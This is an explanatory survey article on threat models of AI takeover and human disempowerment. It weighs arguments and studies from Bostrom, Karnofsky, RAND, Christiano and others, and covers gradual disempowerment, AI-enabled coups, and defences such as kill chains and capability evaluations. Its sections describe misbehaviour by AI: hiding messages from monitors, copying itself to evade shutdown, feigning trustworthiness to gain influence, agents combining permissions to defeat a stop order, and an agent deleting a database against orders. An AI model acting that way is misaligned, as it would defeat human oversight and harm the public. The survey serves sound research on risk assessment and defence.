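An AI too weak to overpower people can't dominate them, while one that is far stronger may have no reason to, if it doesn't need their labour and they can't threaten it. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and notes that it might not exist. A very strong AI could still ruin people by taking the resources they need, without controlling them.

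A rogue AI would also have to gain more from force than from trade. Countries often trade for what they want because war is expensive even for the winner. People attacked by an AI could also retaliate with AI systems of their own. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and want unlimited power, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

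### Disempowerment, collapse and extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that are often confused. Extinction means that no humans survive. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is the lasting form of the sketch's third stage, and it may leave people numerous and prosperous. Evidence for one outcome is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, the survivors of a blackout that killed millions might still be able to govern themselves.

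Lesser losses of control are more common in the literature. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. They sorted possible events into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to stop. An example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they based on an American government threshold for national-level events.
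- **Bounded loss of control** causes severe harm that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation on this scale, since it seems to have done little direct harm to outsiders. The freight company's two days without food deliveries could count as bounded loss of control if the government had then regained control of the ports.

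The scale is much less useful for the third stage. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because it is uncertain, and it would be hard to measure with their method. They used economic damage to estimate both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. The law-abiding AI that owned half the world would do no economic damage, because everyone else would be richer.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Does civilisation still function? | Do people control its future? | Can they recover? |
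|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Most or all | Yes, with damage | Partly | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly all | Possibly | No | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Some | No | Little is left to control | No |
| Extinction | No | No human civilisation remains | No | No |

### Whether AI systems could win by numbers

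In Bostrom's scenario, an AI wins because it is far more intelligent than its opponents. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also win if there were enough of them. His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

Karnofsky took estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI from a report by Cotra, and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. On these assumptions, whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

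Today's language models suggest a much smaller number. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes about two. The computing power for one training run can therefore process three times as many tokens as the training data contained. If the data contained *D* tokens and each copy processes *v* tokens a second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

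*N* = 3*D* / (*v* × 31.5 million)

where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. With 50 trillion tokens of training data and copies that process 50 tokens a second, *N* is about 95,000. Since the copies never sleep, they would put in as many hours as roughly 400,000 full-time workers. That is a very large company, but a long way from a tenth of the world's workforce.

Both inputs are only illustrative. Developers now do a lot of training after the first run, which would raise the number of copies, but copies that read long documents would each use more computing power. Estimates from 2023 ranged from hundreds of thousands of copies to millions. To reach 300 million, training would have to use about 3,000 times as much computing power, relative to running a copy, as it does in this example.

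A lower number weakens the argument less than it might seem. Karnofsky treated the training computers as a starting point, because copies that do valuable work can pay for more hardware, and companies will want to run as many as they can sell.

The assumption that the copies would work together matters more. Millions of copies working for different employers could act as a single force only if they shared an aim and could coordinate without anyone noticing. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach did coordinate, but one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using their message board weeks earlier.

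Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that the AI systems would first look for a safe base, so that people couldn't stop them by switching off the servers. Human allies could buy property and rent servers in their own names, or the systems could fake ordinary work on a company's computers while doing something else. A base with enough weapons and allies might deter an attack, as many small countries do. The essay also compares takeover to a revolution, in which people stay quiet until they see a real chance of winning and then move quickly. Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative, and a hidden base with its own factories is the hardest to believe.

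### An argument in five premises

A more formal argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, someone will.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
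5. If AI that is capable of disempowering humanity tries to, it will succeed.

The case for the first premise is that humans dominate other mammals largely through intelligence. An AI would only have to beat people at enough of the skills that bring power, such as science, engineering and military strategy. Commercial and military competition supports the second premise. So does the falling cost of computing, since a ban would eventually have to restrain a great many groups.

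The third premise is plausible because alignment would have to succeed for all of those groups, and a failure with a system this capable might leave no second chance. The fourth relies on instrumental convergence and on the claim that disempowering humanity would take a very capable AI little effort. The fifth is nearly true by definition, because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried.

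That definition makes the first premise much harder to establish. Whether an AI would succeed depends on who opposes it, and the reasoning behind the third premise assumes a world with many powerful AI systems, at least one of which goes wrong. That system would face all the others, and if some of them were aligned, it might be unable to disempower anyone. A defender can reply that the others might be misaligned too, or that the first capable system might act before it had rivals, but each reply requires an assumption that is not among the five premises.

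The fourth premise also needs substantial support. In Thorstad's example, a system that slightly overvalues green tea would count as misaligned, but it is a large step from that to trying to disempower humanity.

### What AI would still need people for

AI systems' dependence on human labour is a serious obstacle to disempowering humanity. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people mine the metals, build the power plants and chip factories, lay the internet cables and repair all of the infrastructure that AI runs on. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. An AI could do without people only if machines had taken over all of this work, and each step towards that would give people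 a chance to intervene.

Making chips alone requires a long chain of suppliers. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from ASML, factories run by TSMC, and memory from a few Korean and American firms. No company or country controls the whole process. An AI that seized the factories would still need foreign equipment, materials and spare parts.

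*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that power grids, substations and cooling systems take much longer to expand than computing capacity does. A rogue AI could copy itself in an hour, but it would have to wait years for a new substation, and people nearby would see it being built.

A few robots might be able to rebuild industry from scrap after a disaster. Solar panels last for decades, and the robots could salvage chips from abandoned buildings. They might also make new chips with simpler methods that companies reject as too slow and expensive. However, robots built from car parts would probably be clumsier than the robots that built them, and the original robots might wear out long before there was a working chip factory. An AI that started a nuclear war would make its position worse by destroying the factories it needed.

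A rogue AI would find it far easier to wait, because companies want robots for their own reasons. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robotics was developing much more slowly than AI and would probably continue to. RAND, an American policy research organisation, now warns policymakers of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. It adds that existing safety practices for such machines could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. People may have many chances to stop automation, but each time somebody will be making money from continuing it.

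The physical objection is a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against disempowerment. An AI without robots would depend on people, which gives it a reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them govern themselves. Dictators also depend completely on the people they rule. In the freight example, dockers and drivers kept working for ordinary wages, and most had no idea they were supporting a rogue AI.

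### Why killing everyone is harder

RAND's 2025 study shows the same difference by starting from extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove this.

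Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team still concluded that engineered pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, and that very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Neither could happen by accident, and both would be immensely difficult to carry out.

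To succeed, an AI would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support after society collapsed.

Disempowering humanity would require less than causing its extinction. The AI would not have to want anyone dead, and it could rely on human workers indefinitely. It also would not have to reach every remote island. A scattered population is much better protected against extinction than against losing self-government, because governments, banks and grid operators are far fewer than people and much easier to find.

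To disempower humanity, an AI would have to gain and keep control of institutions spread across many countries. These countries have different laws, armies and computer systems, so an AI that won over one president might need a completely different plan for the country next door. Governments with nuclear weapons might also attack if they realised what was happening to a neighbour. RAND's team did not study whether an AI could overcome these obstacles.

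Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Once in control, it could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable criticism of RAND's study, which looks only at direct attacks, but it doesn't help in judging whether an AI could take control, because it assumes the AI already has.

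### How people could fight back

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior American security officials. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

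The participants favoured very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many of these responses were incompatible. Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

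The organisers wrote the agents' spread into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence about how ready officials felt, not about whether real agents could spread that far. The trouble with attribution is more informative, because a government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign enemy might attack the country whose help it needed.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable. All three risked severe damage to everyone else, and Vermeer warned of possible nuclear retaliation.

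These measures are for an AI that has already spread around the world. Stopping one earlier might be hard, according to Vox, because large models already run in several data centres and a rogue AI could quickly copy itself to other servers. But the shortage of suitable machines would slow the copying, and governments could find most of the large data centres and cut their power without affecting the rest of the internet.

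But by then those data centres might be running hospitals, banks and the AI systems that defenders were using to look for the rogue one. A government that switched off every AI system could lose its best chance of finding the few surviving copies of the rogue AI.

Defenders could instead try to make infrastructure so secure that a rogue AI could do little harm even while at large. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that such defences would also work against people who used an obedient AI to seize power, and discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about this approach, even against superintelligence. Defenders would not have to find every copy of the rogue AI, but the defences would have to hold for as long as any copy remained.

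### What would make the loss permanent

A loss of control can last a long time without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from their chance of keeping or regaining it. People in an occupied country may have almost no influence and still have good prospects of liberation. Establishing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why no realistic way to regain control remains, and evidence that people have failed so far is not enough.

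Human tyrannies often end because the ruler dies, the ruler's allies quarrel or the soldiers refuse to shoot. An AI doesn't age, and copies with the same goal may have less to quarrel about. If machines did the work of the police and the army, there would be no soldiers or police officers to refuse orders. The AI could also prevent people from building a rival system, which might otherwise be their best hope.

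A rogue AI's rule might not last. Its copies could diverge as they learned different things, and software that nobody understood could fail in ways nobody could fix. Bales raises the possibility that an AI would disempower people only while it needed their labour or feared their resistance, and then leave them alone. This is more likely if its goals are modest.

An AI's dependence on human workers matters most here, because the people who keep it running can stop. How quickly this would hurt the AI depends on what they withhold. If every chip factory closed tomorrow and 5% of the AI's chips failed each year, about half would still be working after 13 years. But if workers cut the electricity, the data centres would shut down when their backup generators ran out of fuel.

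The AI would need electricity, but so do people, and they would suffer first if the AI had a better supply of fuel. The government in the freight example gave in even though nothing physically prevented it from holding out. Disempowerment would be hardest to reverse once machines could maintain the power plants, make the chips and carry out repairs without human help, and people could not disable those machines or build a rival.

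Before then, humans could still regain control, but doing so might kill millions of people. Whether that counts as a realistic option is partly a moral question, and a rogue AI could influence the answer by making its removal more harmful.

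## Whether the stages are complete and in the right order

In the freight example, one AI system gathered servers and money, then gained influence, and ended with a hold over the food supply that the government did not dare to break. Other scenarios end similarly but skip a stage, change the order, or involve no rogue AI. If several of them are plausible, people could block every step of the three-stage model and still lose control.

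### Self-improvement first

In the best-known older accounts, an AI first becomes far more intelligent. Bostrom's four phases put self-improvement before covert preparation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also expected self-improvement to come first. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), Bostrom later made Yudkowsky's informal early work more systematic.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version with many AI systems instead of one that rewrites itself. In its example, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and 10,000 copies of it design the next generation without human help. On paper, that is the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speed-up, the paper notes, would fit a decade of progress into a year. Research could speed up that much even if a lot of the copies' capacity were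 wasted, for instance if most of them spent their time waiting for computing power to run experiments.

Self-improvement would add a stage at the start and, if it were fast, would also shrink the sketch's first two stages. The AI would grow inside a company that wants it to grow, on computers the company has paid for, so it might not need to steal anything. By the time it acted against people, it might also be strong enough to skip years of lobbying and bribery. Slow self-improvement would change much less, because rivals and regulators would have time to react and the AI would still need allies.

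People would have to start this process. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments might do so despite at least a 10% chance of losing control, if they were more afraid of falling behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is about 33,000 times lower than 10%.

### Attacking without influence

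*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes an escaped AI that steals cryptocurrency, copies itself and blackmails its opponents, much as in the three-stage sketch. It then describes a shorter route, in which the AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds industry under its own control once people are too weak to resist. This route requires no persuasion, payment or threats, so hacking the robots is the only part of the influence stage that remains. The attack itself causes the loss of control.

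Hendrycks and colleagues call the three-stage model a simplified baseline. Its weakest part is what happens after the attack, when the AI could no longer rely on human workers for power, chips and repairs. If it waited years to attack, until robots could replace those workers, it would have to stay hidden or persuade people to tolerate it, and it would then need influence after all.

### Losing power without a takeover

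Suppose the freight example involved no rogue AI. Ports, fuel depots and supermarkets buy scheduling software from ordinary companies because it costs less than employing dispatchers. The dispatchers retire, and nobody trains new ones. Ten years later, a minister who wants to overrule the software finds that no one can run a port without it, even though the software did not plan this, steal anything or lie to anyone.

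Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future as AI replaces people bit by bit. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without human workers. This dependence protects people, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

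In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, households would no longer get most of their income from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. People might still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so a few years of rising wages would not refute the argument.

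Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that rely on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose the people who spread it, which limited its damage. AI systems could keep spreading it without them. The paper's early example of machines helping a cultural pattern to spread is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, though this did little harm.

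*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It states that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but cites a work from 2014. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) judges that disinformation campaigns, a related danger, have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. The economy is a more convincing starting point, since companies already have a reason to replace anyone whose work a machine can do more cheaply.

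People may not notice when the replacement begins. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win business but the AI shifts the values their work expresses, the work can drift away from what people want while a human still signs it. For example, a dispatcher might approve every schedule the software proposes.

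Gradual disempowerment includes the last stage of the three-stage model but not the first. Something like the second stage still happens, but customers and voters hand over the influence themselves.

### Slow failures with sudden endings

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, combines a gradual loss of control with an abrupt one in *What failure looks like*. The gradual loss comes from training AI on what can be measured. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because reports can be counted. A police system trained to reduce reports might succeed by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. People would correct such targets for a while, but eventually the systems would be too complicated to correct without more AI trained in the same way. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone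 wrong.

The abrupt part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. Tests that reward seeming trustworthy would not filter it out. Many such systems could spread through the economy by doing useful work. Then, during a war, a disaster or a serious cyberattack, some would stop cooperating, the disruption would cause others to fail, and people could not recover. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce these systems.

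This reverses much of the three-stage order. The systems first gain influence with everyone's permission, and only at the end do they take what they have no right to. They also don't need a leader or a common plan, because the same crisis gives all of them the same opportunity.

Kasirzadeh describes another slow process with a sudden ending, called the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, harms that people usually class as social problems, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" accounts, in which one overwhelming event does the damage.

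A toy model shows why the trigger could be modest. Suppose a society survives any shock smaller than its resilience, *R*, and the chance of a shock of at least that size is 1/*R* each year. With *R* at 100, the risk of collapse is 1% a year. If small harms reduce *R* by 5% each year, it falls to about 36 after 20 years and the annual risk rises to 2.8%. A shock the society could easily have survived at the start might then destroy it.

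Nobody knows how to measure *R* for a real country, and Kasirzadeh does not specify the critical thresholds. The ending also differs from the sketch's third stage, because after a collapse there may be little left for anyone to control. The model's most doubtful assumption is that nobody repairs the damage. If repairs kept pace with the harm, the risk would stay at 1%.

### Whether people would let it happen

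In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual accounts leave out how people would respond. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that would slow the process. In Jedlička's view, they omit the social mechanisms, such as protest, backlash and organised conflict, through which people have changed the course of earlier technologies.

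English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Those who lose their jobs or autonomy might clash with a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the technology. Countries would also react differently, so disempowerment might not spread everywhere at once.

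People may even act before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expecting superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. Predictions that AI will disempower humanity could therefore help prevent that outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice the process and stop it. They argued that each remedy relies on an institution under the same pressure. For example, citizens might vote for generous public payments to replace lost wages. They would then depend on the state for income, and the state would have less reason to listen to them because it would no longer need their taxes. A country that restricted automation might fall behind rivals that didn't. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence both politicians and public opinion.

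*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason why governments might respond too late. It suggests that visible emergencies would keep taking up their attention, while people's economic role shrank too slowly to count as one. This is plausible, but the paper describes an imagined world around 2049, so it can't show that governments would behave this way.

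These replies show how resistance could fail, but not that it would. Countries already accept some economic cost for labour laws and safety rules, and a country can be somewhat poorer than its neighbours without being conquered. The history of machine-breaking isn't very reassuring, though, since Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived.

A backlash would have real force while AI still relied on human workers but very little afterwards, because a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers. If people react to what they expect, as Jedlička argues, an early backlash is more likely. According to the paper, events could also unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before a sudden revolt, and by then it might be too late.

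The same criticism applies to the three-stage sketch. In the freight example, the public does almost nothing for two years, though dispatchers' unions, rival shipping firms and angry customers would all have reasons to interfere. Jedlička does not rule out takeover attempts, which could happen alongside these conflicts.

### When people seize power with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also describes a seizure of power, but one that people carry out using AI. A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials, but AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. For instance, a head of state might insist on military robots that follow presidential orders, with no clear rule about what they should do when an order is illegal.

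The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until it reached the systems that run an army. Forethought also worries that a few people could have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

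These plotters would already have offices, budgets and data centres, so they would have little to steal. They would also need less influence than earlier plotters, because machines could do work that once required the help of reluctant supporters. Most people would lose their say over the future, but a small group would keep theirs, so humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if the AI later displaced that group. Forethought notes that an AI with hidden goals might help with a coup and then take power itself.

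The takeover could also end more quietly, with leaders relying more and more on their AI's decisions until they are only figureheads. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues call this "takeover from within" in *Paths to failure*.

An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still carry out such a coup, so solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger. But Forethought's scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and two of the three dangers also require governments or armies to give it important roles.

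### Many AI systems at once

Several AI systems could also collude by secretly coordinating against the people who run them. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board that people could read. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) cites research showing that models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so cutting off known channels might not be enough.

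In November they published their own result, that people can lose control even if the systems don't collude. They worked through an example by hand in which five AI agents help to run a country's military computing and the government has ordered a dangerous program to stop. One agent is allowed to label the program critical and prepare a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies registered when the government issued it, so it doesn't apply to the new one. Another agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, then starts the new copy.

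Each of these actions is permitted. No agent can defeat the order alone from the starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents (counting single agents as groups) can, so testing the agents one at a time from that state would miss the problem. Sahoo and Shenk built the example to have this flaw and ran no experiment, so it isn't evidence of how common such flaws are. But it shows that the people in charge can be unable to stop a program even when no AI has planned anything or taken anything without authorisation.

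AI systems with different goals might instead fight each other. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that whichever improves fastest would eventually dominate, because it would have nothing to gain from cooperating with weaker ones. They overlook a standard point from economics, that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade because time spent on one job is not available for another. An AI with limited computing power could gain from trade for the same reason. Their argument is stronger if the leading AI can easily copy itself or take what its rivals have.

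### The human decisions along the way

Losing control of computers does not by itself mean losing control of a country. "Political power is not stored in a data centre," Sahoo and Shenk write. They describe two "human gates" that separate the first loss from the second. First, officials, commanders and technicians must decide whether to go along with whoever claims authority. Second, someone must have enough force and legitimacy to make the new authority effective. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that getting through these gates requires a human political project.

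The evidence comes from ordinary coups. During the 2016 attempt in Turkey, the government kept channels it could use to dispute the plotters' claim that they had already won. Studies of coup attempts in Ghana found that officers acted according to which side they expected to win. An AI that controlled the information officers received might therefore help a coup by making a contested result look settled, but officers would still have to act on that information.

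This is a serious objection to any version of the sketch that jumps from hacked systems to a conquered society. It is strongest while people staff the army and the government. If robots replaced soldiers, as Forethought fears, far fewer people would have the chance to refuse. Gradual disempowerment also avoids the gates, because nobody has to overthrow a government that has already handed its decisions to machines.

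### Several crises together

Bales explores whether AI could cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms that make one another worse. Bales calls this a polycrisis, and starts by assuming that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and new weapons might each be manageable alone, but together they could exhaust the institutions that have to deal with them, as Covid at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people might be slow to act because private hospitals and gated communities would protect them from the worst effects.

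The result could be an extreme concentration of power, or a society that has handed most of its important decisions to AI. Bales notes that harms can also offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other damage. Bales sets such cases aside because the aim is to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely.

A polycrisis could also help a rogue AI like the one in the three-stage model. For example, a bank's fraud team that is busy with a wave of cyberattacks has less time to investigate an unusual small firm in Tallinn that the AI is using.

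### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Clarke and colleagues (2021) sent the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" received 20%. The median combined estimate for the scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the two parts of Christiano's account was 50%. The typical respondent therefore thought a catastrophe was as likely to happen in some other way as through misaligned AI taking control. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario, though perhaps only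 because they had come to expect something else to happen first.

Respondents disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also overlapped, and the survey's definition of a catastrophe included humanity surviving but failing to make good use of AI.

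The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups and included no questions about the three-stage sketch. But it shows that experts were far from agreeing on a single route to catastrophe even before those alternatives had been worked out in detail.

### A sequence, a list or one path

| Scenario | Who acts | Planning and resources | Influence | Final stage |
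|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement first | One AI or many copies | Developers supply the resources | Shorter, perhaps unnecessary | Same, but sooner |
| Direct attack | One AI | Same | Missing, apart from hacking robots | Merged with the attack |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, governments and consumers | Missing | People hand it over | Same |
| Christiano's abrupt failure | Many AI systems | Unauthorised seizure moves to the end | Moves to the start | Sudden |
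| Accumulative risk | No single actor | Missing | Replaced by damage to institutions | Collapse |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | Mostly lawful | Needs fewer supporters | A few people keep control |
| Combined permissions | Several AI agents | No plan, and nothing unauthorised | Missing | A stop order fails |
| Polycrisis | Many people and AI systems | Not required | Not required | Concentrated power or control by AI |

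Even many takeovers by a single AI would not follow the three stages in strict order. Money buys influence, and influence brings in more money, more computing power and protection from shutdown, so the first two stages would probably overlap almost from the start. Part of the order still holds, because an AI needs somewhere to run before it can bribe anyone, and it can't keep control of people who can still switch it off.

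Disempowerment is an outcome rather than a technique, so the sketch doesn't fully fit a list of means like the seven techniques from 80,000 Hours. A list would avoid the problem of order, but it wouldn't explain how servers and bribes could add up to lasting control.

The three-stage model is best read as one path among several. It describes a misaligned AI that can make long plans but is too weak to win openly, in a society that would stop it if people understood what it was doing. A much stronger AI could attack directly. If people were happy to hand over control, the AI wouldn't need to seize it, and if the AI were loyal to a general, the danger would be a coup. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise present gradual delegation to AI as one possible structure that not every route to disempowerment shares.

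These paths can also combine. If a country had let its dispatchers retire and relied on ordinary scheduling software to run its ports, a later takeover would be much easier, because a rogue AI would only have to gain control of the software.

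## Using the stages to decide what to watch for

Even a simplified sequence of stages can help an assessor decide which abilities to test before a system goes into use, which indicators to monitor afterwards and where people could still intervene. An indicator is an observable sign that a step has become possible or has begun. An auditor who checked the freight company's delivery times in the first month, for example, would have found nothing wrong. If she had known the three-stage model, she might have asked who was paying for servers under the name of a defunct project.

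### The kill chain

Computer security has long used a sequence of this kind. "Kill chain" was originally a military term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the effects of an attack on it. Soldiers called it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms company Lockheed Martin adapted the idea to hacking, with seven phases:

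1. **Reconnaissance:** the attackers research a target.
2. **Weaponization:** they hide malicious code in an ordinary-looking file.
3. **Delivery:** they get the file to the victim, for instance by email.
4. **Exploitation:** the code runs, through a software flaw or a careless user.
5. **Installation:** it sets up a lasting way in.
6. **Command and control:** the attackers operate the machine remotely.
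7. **Actions on objectives:** they do what they came for, usually copying data.

For each phase, defenders list the ways they could detect or deceive the attackers, deny them what they need, or disrupt, degrade or destroy the attack. At the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software can detect an attack, and an update that fixes the flaw denies attackers the use of it. Defenders arrange these options in a grid and use the gaps to decide where to spend money.

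Hutchins and colleagues argued that blocking a single phase of an attack is enough to stop it, because attackers have to complete all seven. They also thought that defenders gain from repeated attacks. In their example, defenders block an attack in December and discover a previously unknown software flaw while studying it. In March the attackers change their delivery method but reuse the flaw, and a defence at another phase stops them.

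The model's known weakness is that real attackers skip phases. Microsoft notes that a later catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, uses similar stages but puts them in no fixed order. In 2017 Paul Pols combined the two approaches in a "unified kill chain" with 18 stages. According to a summary of his work on the security site CISO2CISO, case studies disproved the assumption that attackers must pass through every phase. An attacker who skips a phase also avoids the defences there. The summary therefore recommends concentrating on the phases that occur most often or that an attack can't do without.

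Suppose the defences at each of the seven phases independently stop 30% of attacks. About 8% of attacks then get through all seven. If attackers can skip three phases, 24% get through.

A rogue AI could skip more of the kill chain than that. The chain describes an outsider breaking into a trusted network, but companies give AI agents passwords and put them inside. The freight company's system already had the cloud account, so it started with access that a human intruder would have to go through most of the chain to get. Also, defenders can learn from repeated attempts only if they survive the early ones. They have survived so far, and investigators reconstructed the July 2026 breach in detail.

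### Which abilities to test

Most attempts to apply this approach to AI begin with a list of abilities. The most influential list, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), has nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deceiving people, persuading or manipulating them, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning far ahead, developing AI, situational awareness, and self-proliferation (breaking out, earning money and running other AI systems). "Extreme" harm includes tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the widespread disempowerment of the public and governments.

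Planning, situational awareness and self-proliferation belong mainly to the first stage. Deception, persuasion and political strategy belong mainly to the second, and hacking belongs to both. Only weapons acquisition has much to do with the third, though an AI could disempower people without weapons.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Tests of inclination would check, for example, whether it resists shutdown or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. They also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Under this rule, assessors can act without first working out a model's motives. But as models improve, more of them will count as highly dangerous, and release decisions will depend increasingly on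 the tests of inclination, which are less reliable.

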